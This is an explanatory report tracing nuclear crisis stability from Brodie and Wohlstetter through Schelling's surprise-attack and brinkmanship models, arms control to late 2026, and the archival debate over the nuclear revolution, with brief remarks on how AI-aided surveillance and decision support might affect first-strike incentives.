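# Nuclear crisis stability from the atomic bomb to artificial intelligence

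## What nuclear crisis stability means and how the atomic bomb made it a problem

Nuclear crisis stability is the absence of pressure on either side to strike first during a confrontation between nuclear-armed states. If each state keeps part of its arsenal on submarines that the other cannot find, a leader who receives an alarming report can wait and check it, because the submarines would survive an attack. If the same weapons are instead on bombers at a few known airfields, waiting is dangerous. Whoever attacks first may destroy the other's bombers on the ground, and because both leaders know this, each has some reason to suspect that the other is about to attack. That suspicion could lead to war even if both governments want to avoid it.

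The atomic bomb created this problem, and for eighty years the answers have depended mainly on hardware: where the weapons are, how fast they arrive and whether an order to fire them would get through. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant to all of these, since software might help to find hidden launchers, shorten the time for decisions or advise the people who make them. How much AI changes is in dispute, and the dispute is hard to understand without the history.

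### What was new in 1945

Bombers had destroyed cities before Hiroshima. The American strategist Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, granted that TNT and incendiaries could wreck a city as thoroughly as an atomic bomb, but he thought the atomic bomb was new in that it would "concentrate the violence in terms of time". Strategic bombing in the Second World War had done its damage gradually, over long campaigns in which the two air forces also fought each other for control of the sky. With atomic bombs, a few aircraft at extreme altitude could do what had once taken a great air force, so destroying each target took fewer resources as well as less time.

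That meant air defence could no longer rely on wearing down the attacker over many raids. A defence that shoots down a tenth of the attackers on every raid leaves a conventional bomber force with about a third of its aircraft after ten raids. But atomic bombers need only one raid, and the same defence lets nine out of ten of them through. Brodie observed that even an inferior air force could usually get through if it accepted heavy losses, and he doubted that anyone could build adequate shelters.

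J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie answered that this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear, since a state gains very little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours or days before it loses its own. He thought that a good chance of retaliation, or even just the belief that there was one, would be enough to deter an attack.

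This is *deterrence*, which means discouraging an action by making the expected loss from it exceed the expected gain. A government is deterred if it leaves its neighbour's capital alone because it expects to lose its own in return. If an attacker values victory at G, would lose C to retaliation, and puts the chance of retaliation at p, deterrence holds as long as p × C is greater than G. When retaliation would destroy most of a country's cities, C is so large that a modest p is enough.

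Brodie's essay is famous for its conclusion that the main purpose of the American military had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." People who quote the line tend to omit his condition that any security programme must first guarantee that the country could hit back after an attack. He thought that a bomb usable without fear of retaliation would encourage aggression. He also worried that a single bomb might throw the whole response into confusion, because the president, the successors to the presidency and the top military authorities all worked in one city. What he had in mind is now called *nuclear command and control* (NC3). It consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders, or withholds, nuclear use. Examples include a radar station, the officer who reads its screen and the telephone line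 to the president.

### Why deterrence was not automatic

The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons when Brodie wrote, and he expected it to be short-lived. It ended in August 1949 with the first Soviet test. Thermonuclear weapons, which use a fission explosion to ignite the fusion of hydrogen, came next. The first American test of such a device, in November 1952, released about 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. A warhead on that scale can wreck an airfield without landing very close to it. In 1957 the Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile and used the same type of rocket to put the satellite Sputnik into orbit. A missile could travel between the two countries in about thirty minutes, while a bomber took hours.

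By then many commentators thought that the two arsenals cancelled each other out. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, thought this was complacent. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) wrote that deterrence "is not automatic". He argued that it depends on how many weapons would still work after the strongest attack the enemy could make, rather than on how many each side has.

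The argument depends on a distinction still central to the field, between a first strike and a second-strike capability. A *first strike* is a nuclear attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used, such as a salvo against all its bomber bases. A *second-strike capability* is the ability to absorb such an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. A submarine that survives the salvo and can still fire its missiles provides one. *Counterforce* means attacking, or being able to attack, an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. The same warhead is a counterforce weapon when aimed at a missile silo but not when aimed at a factory district.

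Wohlstetter's best example was his reply to the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were dispersed to ten sites and given extremely strong shelters, each would have only about a one in a million chance of surviving. The Soviet Union could fire a thousand missiles at each bomber. If each missile had an independent chance of only 1.4 per cent of destroying its target, a bomber would survive all thousand about once in a million times.

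Surviving an attack is only one of six hurdles for a retaliatory force. In peacetime, it has to operate at a bearable cost and without accidents. Once attacked, it must survive, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. The probabilities multiply, so a force with an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles would deliver only about a third of its weapons. Wohlstetter also criticised the popular remedies. Published figures implied that about four per cent of American bombers were in the air at any moment, some of them without bombs, though many people believed it was a third. Dispersal helped, but an extra base cost the defender far more than an extra weapon cost the attacker.

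The near future was less dangerous than he feared. By late 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles at most. But the point about survival did not depend on that forecast, and nobody has since found a way around it.

Bombers that could not survive an attack on the ground could take off as soon as radar reported one, but the other side might mistake a launch on a false alarm for an attack. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of the stability idea, traces how this kind of launch became policy. Wohlstetter's group recommended it in 1956, and by October 1957 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, was putting up to a third of its aircraft on fifteen-minute alert. The planners knew they would be reacting to false alarms, so they required bombers to fly to a set point and continue only if they received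 a further order. When the general in command explained this to the National Security Council in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for an attack and fire. That month, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, publicly described the same possibility, in which the two countries' bomber fleets would meet over the Arctic and each side would take the other's bombers as proof of an attack.

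*Launch on warning* means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. For example, a president might order the launch of silo-based missiles while the incoming warheads are still ten minutes away. This worries people more than launching bombers does, because missiles can't turn back. If the sensors were wrong, the president would have started the war.

Submarines eased the pressure to launch missiles quickly, because an enemy could not find and destroy them first. The first American submarine to carry long-range ballistic missiles, the USS *George Washington*, went on patrol in November 1960, and the Soviet Union built up a comparable fleet over the following decade. With submarines at sea, and with missiles in hardened silos and later on trucks, both countries reached *mutual vulnerability*, in which each could destroy the other even after being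 attacked. Historians and political scientists have long argued about whether this condition changed how states behave, in a debate over what they call the nuclear revolution.

### Treaties, and nine nuclear-armed states

Washington and Moscow eventually wrote some of this reasoning into treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 bound them to leave most of their territory undefended against missiles. It followed Wohlstetter's logic, since a country with good defences might hope to strike first and then shoot down the weakened retaliation. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced limits on offensive missiles in the same year. A 1987 treaty abolished ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, and the 1991 START treaty cut long-range forces. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, and the 1987 agreement collapsed in 2019.

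Meanwhile, other states acquired the bomb. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never acknowledged its arsenal. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, was meant to stop more states acquiring the bomb. The UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and the nuclear-weapon states commit themselves to pursuing disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties.

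The number of nuclear warheads worldwide peaked at around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), put the total at 12,187 in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads; the usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 in a year. China had some 620 warheads, up from 600, and already had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Most Chinese warheads are stored away from their missiles, but Kristensen and Korda think that up to 34 may now be with operational forces. They interpret this change,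 and China's development of an early-warning system, as an effort to strengthen its second strike.

### Arms control at the end of 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). The treaty was signed in April 2010, took effect in February 2011, and was extended for five years in 2021, before Russia suspended it in February 2023, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026). It expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Guterres (2026) pointed out in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that, for the first time in more than half a century, no binding limits apply to the two largest arsenals.

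New START's expiry did not set off an immediate build-up. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits informally for a year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but that Washington never formally replied. Six days after the treaty lapsed, the Russian foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Secretary of State Marco Rubio stated the American position that arms control without China is no longer possible. Kimball (2026) attacked this position in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*. China's answer is that the United States and Russia, which have larger arsenals, should cut first.

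The loss of New START's limits endangers crisis stability mainly because both countries could add warheads quickly, using missiles that can carry more than they do now. Liang noted that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the treaty's negotiations, warned the Senate that Russia could add warheads faster if the United States began a build-up. Each side will also know less about what the other is doing because the treaty's declarations, which Kristensen and Korda also used as a source, have stopped.

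The five-yearly review of the NPT ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran, which Iran rejected. Iran wanted the text to condemn US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. The drafts support this. According to the UN, negotiators dropped the call for a successor to New START and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control between the first version and the fourth. The next review is in 2031.

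Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces the phrase to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no timetable in the text and no plan for arms control talks. A day later the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to say that formal dialogue would begin, either with Washington alone or among the three, Kommersant reported in *Рябков* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) judged the declaration weaker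 than a 2022 statement by the five recognised nuclear powers, which at least named a world without nuclear weapons as the goal. As of December, no negotiations are under way.

### What "strategic stability" covers, and where AI comes in

The three presidents also committed themselves to "maintaining strategic stability" but did not define it. In this report, the term is broader than crisis stability and means that rivals have no strong incentive either to strike first or to race in arms. Two states with safe submarine fleets that still added a hundred missiles a year would have crisis stability but not strategic stability.

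Scholars and officials differ on how broadly to define stability. *Introduction*, the essay that opens a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies, first defines it narrowly, as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. It then takes up the historian Francis Gavin's suggestion that the concept should also include the spread of militarily useful technology to more states. Ryabkov went further in November, arguing that it would be rash to reduce stability to nuclear weapons when new kinds of arms are appearing.

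Wilson argues that the economist Thomas Schelling imported the idea of stability in 1958 from the macroeconomic models of his youth, although most strategists have treated it as following from the logic of deterrence. Wilson says that Wohlstetter and others then used the idea to justify basing plans they already favoured. That argument is a good reason to be suspicious when a government calls its own new missile stabilising. It gives less reason to doubt that the underlying problem is real, because by Wilson's own dates the studies of vulnerable bomber bases came before Schelling's paper.

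Two kinds of AI software could affect crisis stability. In *machine learning*, a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. For example, a program can learn from thousands of satellite photographs to pick out missile trucks. *Generative AI* is trained on large data sets to produce text, images, code or plans. A language model, for instance, could draft a list of military options for a commander. *Introduction* warns that sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons combined might threaten mobile missiles that now survive by hiding, and that tired leaders might trust a machine's answer too readily. It adds that the same tools might help people distinguish a true signal from noise and avoid a mistake. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many command systems, and that heavy secrecy leaves analysts to assume it does mostly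 support work such as maintenance and training.

### The evidence, and the limit on all of it

Researchers have studied these questions using formal models, archives and statistics on past disputes, case histories of crises and false alarms, and engineering estimates of what sensors can find. More recently, they have run survey experiments and war games with people and used language models to simulate crises. Official records show some of what governments have adopted or promised.

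None of these can observe the event in question. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only in August 1945, against a country that had none. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other a few times since: the Soviet Union and China on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) cites the 2025 war as a warning about attacks on nuclear-related sites. No war between two nuclear-armed states has become nuclear, which is reassuring but very little data. Even if each of those three conflicts had carried an independent 63 per cent risk of nuclear use, there would have been about a one in twenty chance that all three stayed non-nuclear.

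## Theoretical models of why a crisis can tip into a first strike

Most of what strategists believe about how a nuclear first strike would begin comes from models. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two governments that both prefer peace could reason their way into a war. He reprinted the paper in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), and theorists still start from it.

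Thomas Schelling's "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack" opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar might shoot because he expects the householder to, and the householder knows this, so he has a reason to shoot first. The burglar knows that too. Schelling ended the chain with "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must."

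He then gave the situation numbers. These are the payoffs to one side, and the other side's are the same:

| | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **You attack** | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best result for both sides, and a successful surprise attack is worth half as much. If each side were sure that the other would wait, neither would attack. Schelling therefore added a small probability that each side attacks anyway, because of madness, a mistake, or preferences that differ from those in the table. With these payoffs, waiting is still better as long as that probability is below 0.5.

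Schelling was looking for a multiplier, in which small fears build on each other to produce a large one, but at first he didn't find it. When both sides know the two probabilities, war is certain if either probability is high enough to justify attacking at once. If neither is, both governments can see that and have no reason to fear each other's fear, so the fear of being feared adds nothing to the risk of war.

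To make fear compound gradually in his model, Schelling had to change how the players decide. A householder who might shoot out of nervousness rather than calculation frightens the burglar, whose fear makes the householder more nervous. A government that decides by vote can behave the same way if its members have different breaking points and attendance varies.

Schelling's most important example was a warning system whose operators can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. If they demand less evidence before reporting an attack, they will miss fewer real ones but raise more false alarms. A government that becomes more afraid will sensibly tell its operators to react sooner, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent then has more to fear and does the same. Depending on the technology, the risk may settle at a higher level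 or keep rising. Schelling found that two equally trustworthy rivals who had to have identical warning systems might both be safer with none. He saw no easy way to enforce such a bargain, because neither side can observe how much evidence the other will demand.

### The first-strike threshold

A simpler version of the argument needs only three costs. Let peace cost 0, striking first cost *f*, and being struck first cost *s*, which is larger than *f*. Let *p* be the probability that the other side is about to attack. A government that strikes pays *f* for certain. One that waits pays *s* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so waiting costs *p* × *s* on average. Striking is cheaper when *p* × *s* is greater than *f*, which means when *p* is greater than *f*/*s*. (This leaves out the case in which both attack at once, which Schelling counted separately.)

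Suppose that being struck first would mean a loss of 100. If most of the enemy's weapons would survive a first strike, striking first might mean a loss of 90, and a leader should wait unless an attack is at least 90 per cent likely. If a first strike would destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons, the loss might be only 20, and the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. The leader with the lower threshold isn't more warlike and would still prefer peace to a successful first strike, but would lose less by striking an enemy who wasn't going to attack.

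To see how fear can feed on itself, suppose that neither leader knows the other's threshold. Let *q* be the chance of an unprovoked attack, and let *F*(*p*) be the share of possible opponents whose threshold lies below *p*, and who would therefore strike if they thought an attack on themselves that likely. The total danger is

*p* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *F*(*p*).

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Schelling's. If *q* is 0.05 and thresholds are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, no opponent would strike over a 5 per cent risk, so *F*(0.05) is zero and *p* stays at 0.05. If thresholds are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, about 6 per cent of possible opponents would strike over a 5 per cent risk, which raises *p* to 0.11. At 0.11 more opponents would strike, which raises *p* to 0.18, and it then climbs through 0.26, 0.36, 0.48, 0.62, 0.79 and 0.99 to 1. Each step is a round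 of "he thinks that I think", so one leader could reason through all of them in an afternoon.

In between, a crisis can be calm but fragile. With thresholds spread between 0.1 and 0.9, *p* again stays at 0.05 if nothing disturbs it. But if a false alarm or a rumour pushes both leaders' estimates above roughly 0.37, they keep rising to 1. After a smaller scare, they fall back. With thresholds between 0.2 and 1, *p* would fall back even if a scare pushed it to 0.5. Two pairs of rivals could therefore look equally peaceful for years but respond very differently to the same false alarm.

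### Brinkmanship as a competition in risk

Schelling thought that governments could use the risk of war to put pressure on each other, as well as try to reduce it. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. But a government can take a step that *might* lead to war through a process that neither side fully controls. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". It can work if the opponent believes that people panic, misread signals and lose track of their own forces, even if the opponent doubts that anyone would choose nuclear war.

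This changes the purpose of limited war. American troops in Europe were often described as a trip wire, which would either set off a general war or fail to. Schelling preferred to imagine a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the odds of detonation rising as the enemy advanced. One advantage of threatening a risk is that the threat may fail without disaster. If a state threatens a one-in-twenty chance of general war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, the odds are still nineteen to one against general war. But surviving such a crisis proves little, and Schelling compared it to surviving one round of Russian roulette.

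In *brinkmanship*, each side raises the shared risk of war until the other gives way. Suppose a disputed city is worth 10 to one state and 30 to its rival, and either would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The first state should back down once the risk of war passes about 1 per cent, and its rival at about 3 per cent. If both knew these limits, the state that cared less would concede at the start and there would be no crisis, so the danger comes from uncertainty about them. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Powell modelled brinkmanship as bargaining in which each state is uncertain of the other's resolve.

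Older accounts of brinkmanship gave the military balance almost no role. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, included it by assuming that a state that uses more force is more likely to win but also raises the nuclear risk. In his model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be more determined. *Threading the Needle* (2025) addresses a related dispute about whether conventional force coerces a nuclear-armed opponent by winning battles or by raising the risk of nuclear war. It argues that a challenger needs both a conventional option that can succeed without crossing certain escalation thresholds and a strong nuclear retaliatory force.

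Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, disagrees with Powell that more force always means more risk. In Schram's model the risk builds up over time, and evenly matched armies fight for longer. If *w* is the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, the probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

*n* / (*n* + *a*/(*w*(1 − *w*))),

where *n* is the rate at which accidents and misjudgements turn the war nuclear and *a* sets how fast wars end by ordinary means. With *a* at 1 and *n* at 0.4, which are illustrative values, an even match carries a 9 per cent risk. If the defender is 90 per cent likely to win, the risk is about 3.5 per cent. A state that fears escalation may therefore use overwhelming force to finish quickly, which is how Schram explains the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. But the result depends on the assumption that speed is safe.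 Schram leaves to later research the possibility that a large opening blow, or decisions made in a hurry, would be riskier than a long war.

### The stability-instability paradox and inadvertent escalation

If secure nuclear forces make nuclear war less likely, they may also make smaller wars look safer, a problem known as the *stability-instability paradox*. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, found a clear statement of it from 1956 by the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart, though scholars usually associate it with the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who set out the logic in 1965. During the Cold War, some American strategists worried that a stable nuclear balance would encourage the Soviet Union to invade Western Europe. They wanted to keep a conventional war "coupled" to a nuclear one, which meant preserving some of the instability that arms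 controllers were trying to remove.

Kroenig and Trager model the stability-instability paradox in two stages. Either state can start a conventional war, and if one does, both must decide at the same moment whether to launch nuclear weapons. If even one arsenal is vulnerable, both states have a reason to launch first, one to destroy the weapons and the other to use them before they are lost. Neither state starts a conventional war, because each can foresee that it would lead to a nuclear one. Once both have a second-strike capability, the fear of escalation weakens and conventional war becomes possible.

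The result does not hold in every case. The same model has another solution, in which nobody ever fights because everyone expects an immediate nuclear attack. Kroenig and Trager set it aside because nuclear-armed states have fought each other. They also point out that the paradox can reverse if nuclear war starts by chance rather than by choice. A stronger state might then hold back for fear of escalation, and its weaker rival might attack because it expects this restraint. They think such cases are rare, but Schram's model gives some reason to doubt that. In disputes that neither side cares much about, a higher nuclear risk can make the defender unwilling to fight and so invite a challenge.

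The political scientist Barry Posen described how a conventional war could undermine the nuclear balance without anyone intending it, a process known as *inadvertent escalation*. As Schram summarises the argument, a state in a long war may attack its opponent's communications or command posts for ordinary military reasons. If the opponent's nuclear forces depend on the same equipment, it may fear that it is losing its ability to retaliate. A navy hunting submarines that threaten its convoys might also sink one that carries nuclear missiles.

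An attack like this moves the victim closer to the threshold in two ways. It looks like the opening of a first strike, which raises the victim's estimate of *p*. It also lowers the threshold by raising *s*, because a state that has lost its command posts would suffer more if it waited and a nuclear attack came. In inadvertent escalation, unlike brinkmanship, the attacker isn't trying to raise the risk and may not notice that it has.

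### Fear spirals and failures of deterrence

Whether a government in a crisis should reassure the other side or look tough depends on the kind of crisis. Baliga and Sjöström (2019) distinguish two kinds in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*. In a *fear spiral*, aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other. The classic example is the stag hunt, in which hunters who trust each other can catch a stag together, but any hunter who doubts the rest will chase a rabbit instead. In a *failure of deterrence*, each side is aggressive because it expects the other to back down. The classic example is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Economists call actions in the stag hunt strategic complements and those in chicken strategic substitutes.

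In Baliga and Sjöström's own model, two states each hold part of a disputed territory, and each decides whether to seize more without knowing how averse the other is to doing so. If only one state moves, the other can concede or fight. If both move, they fight. The model produces fear spirals when the losses from war are fairly small and moving first brings a large advantage, and otherwise it is a game of chicken.

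The policies that can prevent war depend on whether the danger is a fear spiral or a game of chicken. According to an earlier version, Baliga and Sjöström (2017), talks between the two sides can restore trust and prevent a war in a fear spiral, while a third party that wants war can start one by sending alarming messages. Such messages don't work in chicken, but a peacemaker can prevent a war there by persuading one side to back down. The same paper also finds that when the harm a war would do rises from a low level, both states become readier to concede, which makes challenging them more tempting and war more likely. Further increases reduce the danger only when the harm is already very high.

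Nuclear crises are not always games of chicken, even though nuclear war is extremely costly. In this model, a state that stays passive can always avoid war by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström note that if states instead feared a surprise attack that led automatically to war, a high cost of war combined with a large advantage from moving first could produce fear spirals. Whether nuclear forces can survive an attack therefore matters. If both sides have secure submarines, a crisis is mostly a test of nerve, and the main danger is that one side misjudges the other's resolve. If the forces are vulnerable, measures meant to show resolve, such as putting missiles on alert, may cause the attack they were supposed to deter.

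### How far to trust the models

All these models assume that governments weigh costs and probabilities, but Field (2014) argues in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* that if they really did, the world would already have had a nuclear war. Field recalls that John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, saw the Cold War as a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. Von Neumann therefore wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union at once. It never did, and Field concludes that deterrence works only because people aren't purely rational and self-interested.

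This argument is too broad, because von Neumann's conclusion follows only if a first strike is better than peace, which would make *f* negative. In Schelling's table peace is better, and a government that expects retaliation has a selfish reason to wait. Field's argument is stronger when applied to retaliation. A government whose cities were already in ruins would gain little by destroying the enemy's, and a purely self-interested attacker might count on it not to retaliate. Deterrence therefore depends partly on anger, duty or standing orders, none of which appear in the payoffs.

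The assumptions about information matter more than those about rationality. Schelling's model has no spiral when governments are perfectly informed, and the spiral in the example above occurs only if leaders don't know each other's thresholds. Real leaders know even less, since they also have to guess *q* and how many of their own weapons would survive. As Schelling conceded, a state is not a single person with a single threshold, and its decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished and who argues most forcefully. A government may therefore not know its own threshold until it reaches it.

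Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, objects to how Schelling used these ideas. In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, a book about reducing the danger of a war nobody wants. That July, during the crisis over West Berlin, President John F. Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling recommended nearly the opposite. If the United States had to use nuclear weapons, Schelling wrote, it should plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". It would use them mainly to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of general war, and destroying targets would be incidental.

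Gavin points out that the Soviet leaders might have mistaken a demonstration for the start of a full attack. Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official at the time, later called the idea a "mug's game". He expected three weapons to bring six in reply, then twelve, until somebody decided that the point was to strike first on a large scale. Gavin attributes the contradiction to American aims. A country that wanted only to protect itself could accept mutual vulnerability, but the United States had promised to defend West Berlin and needed some way to make its nuclear threats believable.

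The objection is a good one, but the two recommendations are sometimes compatible. Securing forces raises thresholds, while brinkmanship deliberately raises *q*. In the earlier example, suppose a government raises *q* from 0.05 to 0.15 to pressure its rival. If thresholds lie between 0.2 and 1, the total danger rises only to 0.15. If they lie between 0.1 and 0.9, it rises to 1. Brinkmanship is survivable only if no likely opponent has a threshold low enough to react to the added risk, and the government has to guess whether that is so.

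Gavin also doubts the history behind the models. Schelling's generation saw Pearl Harbor as an attack without warning and the First World War as a product of mobilisation timetables. Most historians now think that political decisions caused both wars, and Gavin finds little evidence that military pressures alone have ever started one. This is a reason to think that *q* and *p* are usually low when there is no serious political quarrel. The history is less reassuring about what happens during such a quarrel, because no earlier weapon could destroy a country's main forces in half an hour.

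### What technology can change

Technology can change most of the quantities in these models, most directly *f*/*s*. Better sensors, more accurate missiles and missile defences all reduce the retaliation that an attacker should expect, which lowers *f* and the threshold with it. Hidden submarines and mobile launchers raise both. If an enemy's forces were completely safe, striking first would save nothing, so *f* would equal *s* and no suspicion short of certainty would justify an attack.

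Size can also protect a missile force, as Schelling showed with a simple calculation. Suppose that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, and that the defender needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate. An attacker needs about 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to that level, 800 for a force of 400, and 2,400 for a force of 800. Larger arsenals on both sides can therefore be more stable than small ones. But Schelling assumed that the attacker couldn't see which shots had missed. If it could, and fired again only at the surviving missiles, about 1,400 would be enough against the force of 800. Better surveillance can thus reduce the number of missiles an attacker needs, even if the missiles don't improve. Judging how much AI could add to surveillance requires engineering estimates.

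Technology also affects *q*. Schram expects the risk of unintended nuclear use to be higher where launch decisions are decentralised or automated, where arsenals are larger, and where the fighting is close to nuclear infrastructure. Safer warheads and better locks would reduce it.

Decision time limits how good the estimate of *p* can be, though it doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. On a quiet day, when the prior chance of an attack is one in a thousand, an alarm raises that chance to only about 9 per cent. In a crisis, when the prior chance is already 5 per cent, the same alarm raises it to 84 per cent. A leader with a threshold of 0.9 would wait, but one with a threshold of 0.2 would fire. If there is time to check a second, independent sensor of the same quality and it reports nothing, the estimate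 falls back to 5 per cent. A faster missile that leaves no time for this check could therefore let a false alarm start a war, which software that speeds up the check could prevent.

Leaders act on what they believe about the other side. A government that thinks its launchers have been found will behave as if they had been, even if it is wrong. Schelling therefore thought that a state might gain by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise, or by paying for its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, and who should each be willing to buy the other's padlock if the other can't afford one.

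## Archival and statistical tests of whether the bomb changed how states behave

If neither of two rivals can disarm the other, neither can win a nuclear war between them. The *nuclear revolution* thesis holds that this changed how such states compete, including in peacetime. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known statement of the thesis in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). His predictions make it possible to compare the thesis with the historical record.

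In a retrospective that Gavin introduced in *Book Review Roundtable*, Nina Tannenwald quotes Jervis's list of predictions. If Jervis was right, the superpowers would stay at peace and crises would be rare. Neither side would push a bargaining advantage to the limit, and the status quo would be fairly easy to preserve. The outcome of a dispute would depend very little on who had the stronger nuclear or conventional forces.

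*Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) sets out what else should follow from mutual vulnerability. Without nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually wins a war, so governments collect arms, allies and bases, and worry when a rival's economy grows faster than their own. Under mutual vulnerability, the loser can still destroy the winner, so extra missiles add nothing, an ally's army can't tip the balance, and a trade deal that benefits the rival slightly more is harmless. Intercontinental missiles also make forward bases unnecessary.

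Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international politics, argued in a 1981 essay subtitled *More May Be Better* that new nuclear states would face the same dangers as the old ones and become just as cautious, so a gradual spread of the bomb might make war less likely. Few other supporters of the thesis went that far. Most didn't welcome proliferation, though many thought the world could live with it.

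### The archival case against the thesis

The superpowers kept competing. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press ask why, and doubt that leaders could have misread their own situation for seventy-five years. They studied past nuclear postures, modelled whether attacks on them would have worked, and concluded that a secure second-strike capability is harder to acquire and keep than the nuclear revolution thesis assumes.

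One of their examples is the small Soviet arsenal of the 1950s. In peacetime it made an American attack less likely, because a few surviving bombs could have done terrible damage. If war had started anyway, it would have been the first American target. A state with a small force therefore has good reason to build more, and its rival has good reason to keep looking for ways to destroy what it builds. A Carnegie Endowment review of the debate (2023) quotes Lieber and Press as saying that both superpowers knew the benefits of nuclear primacy and that "neither was willing to risk falling behind."

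Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) examines the 1970s, when the thesis should hold up well because both superpowers had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines. Green read declassified documents from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. According to Avey's summary, American negotiators used the SALT talks to limit the number of Soviet weapons while protecting the American lead in quality, and all three presidents used arms control to resist pressure at home for a less competitive policy. The agreements usually cited as proof that Washington accepted mutual vulnerability were therefore partly a way to compete with the Soviet Union.

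Green argues that this made sense even if nobody could win a war. A rival that falls behind may spend money on defence instead of attack, or stop contesting a region. Allies may also find an American promise of protection more believable, and so have less reason to build their own bombs.

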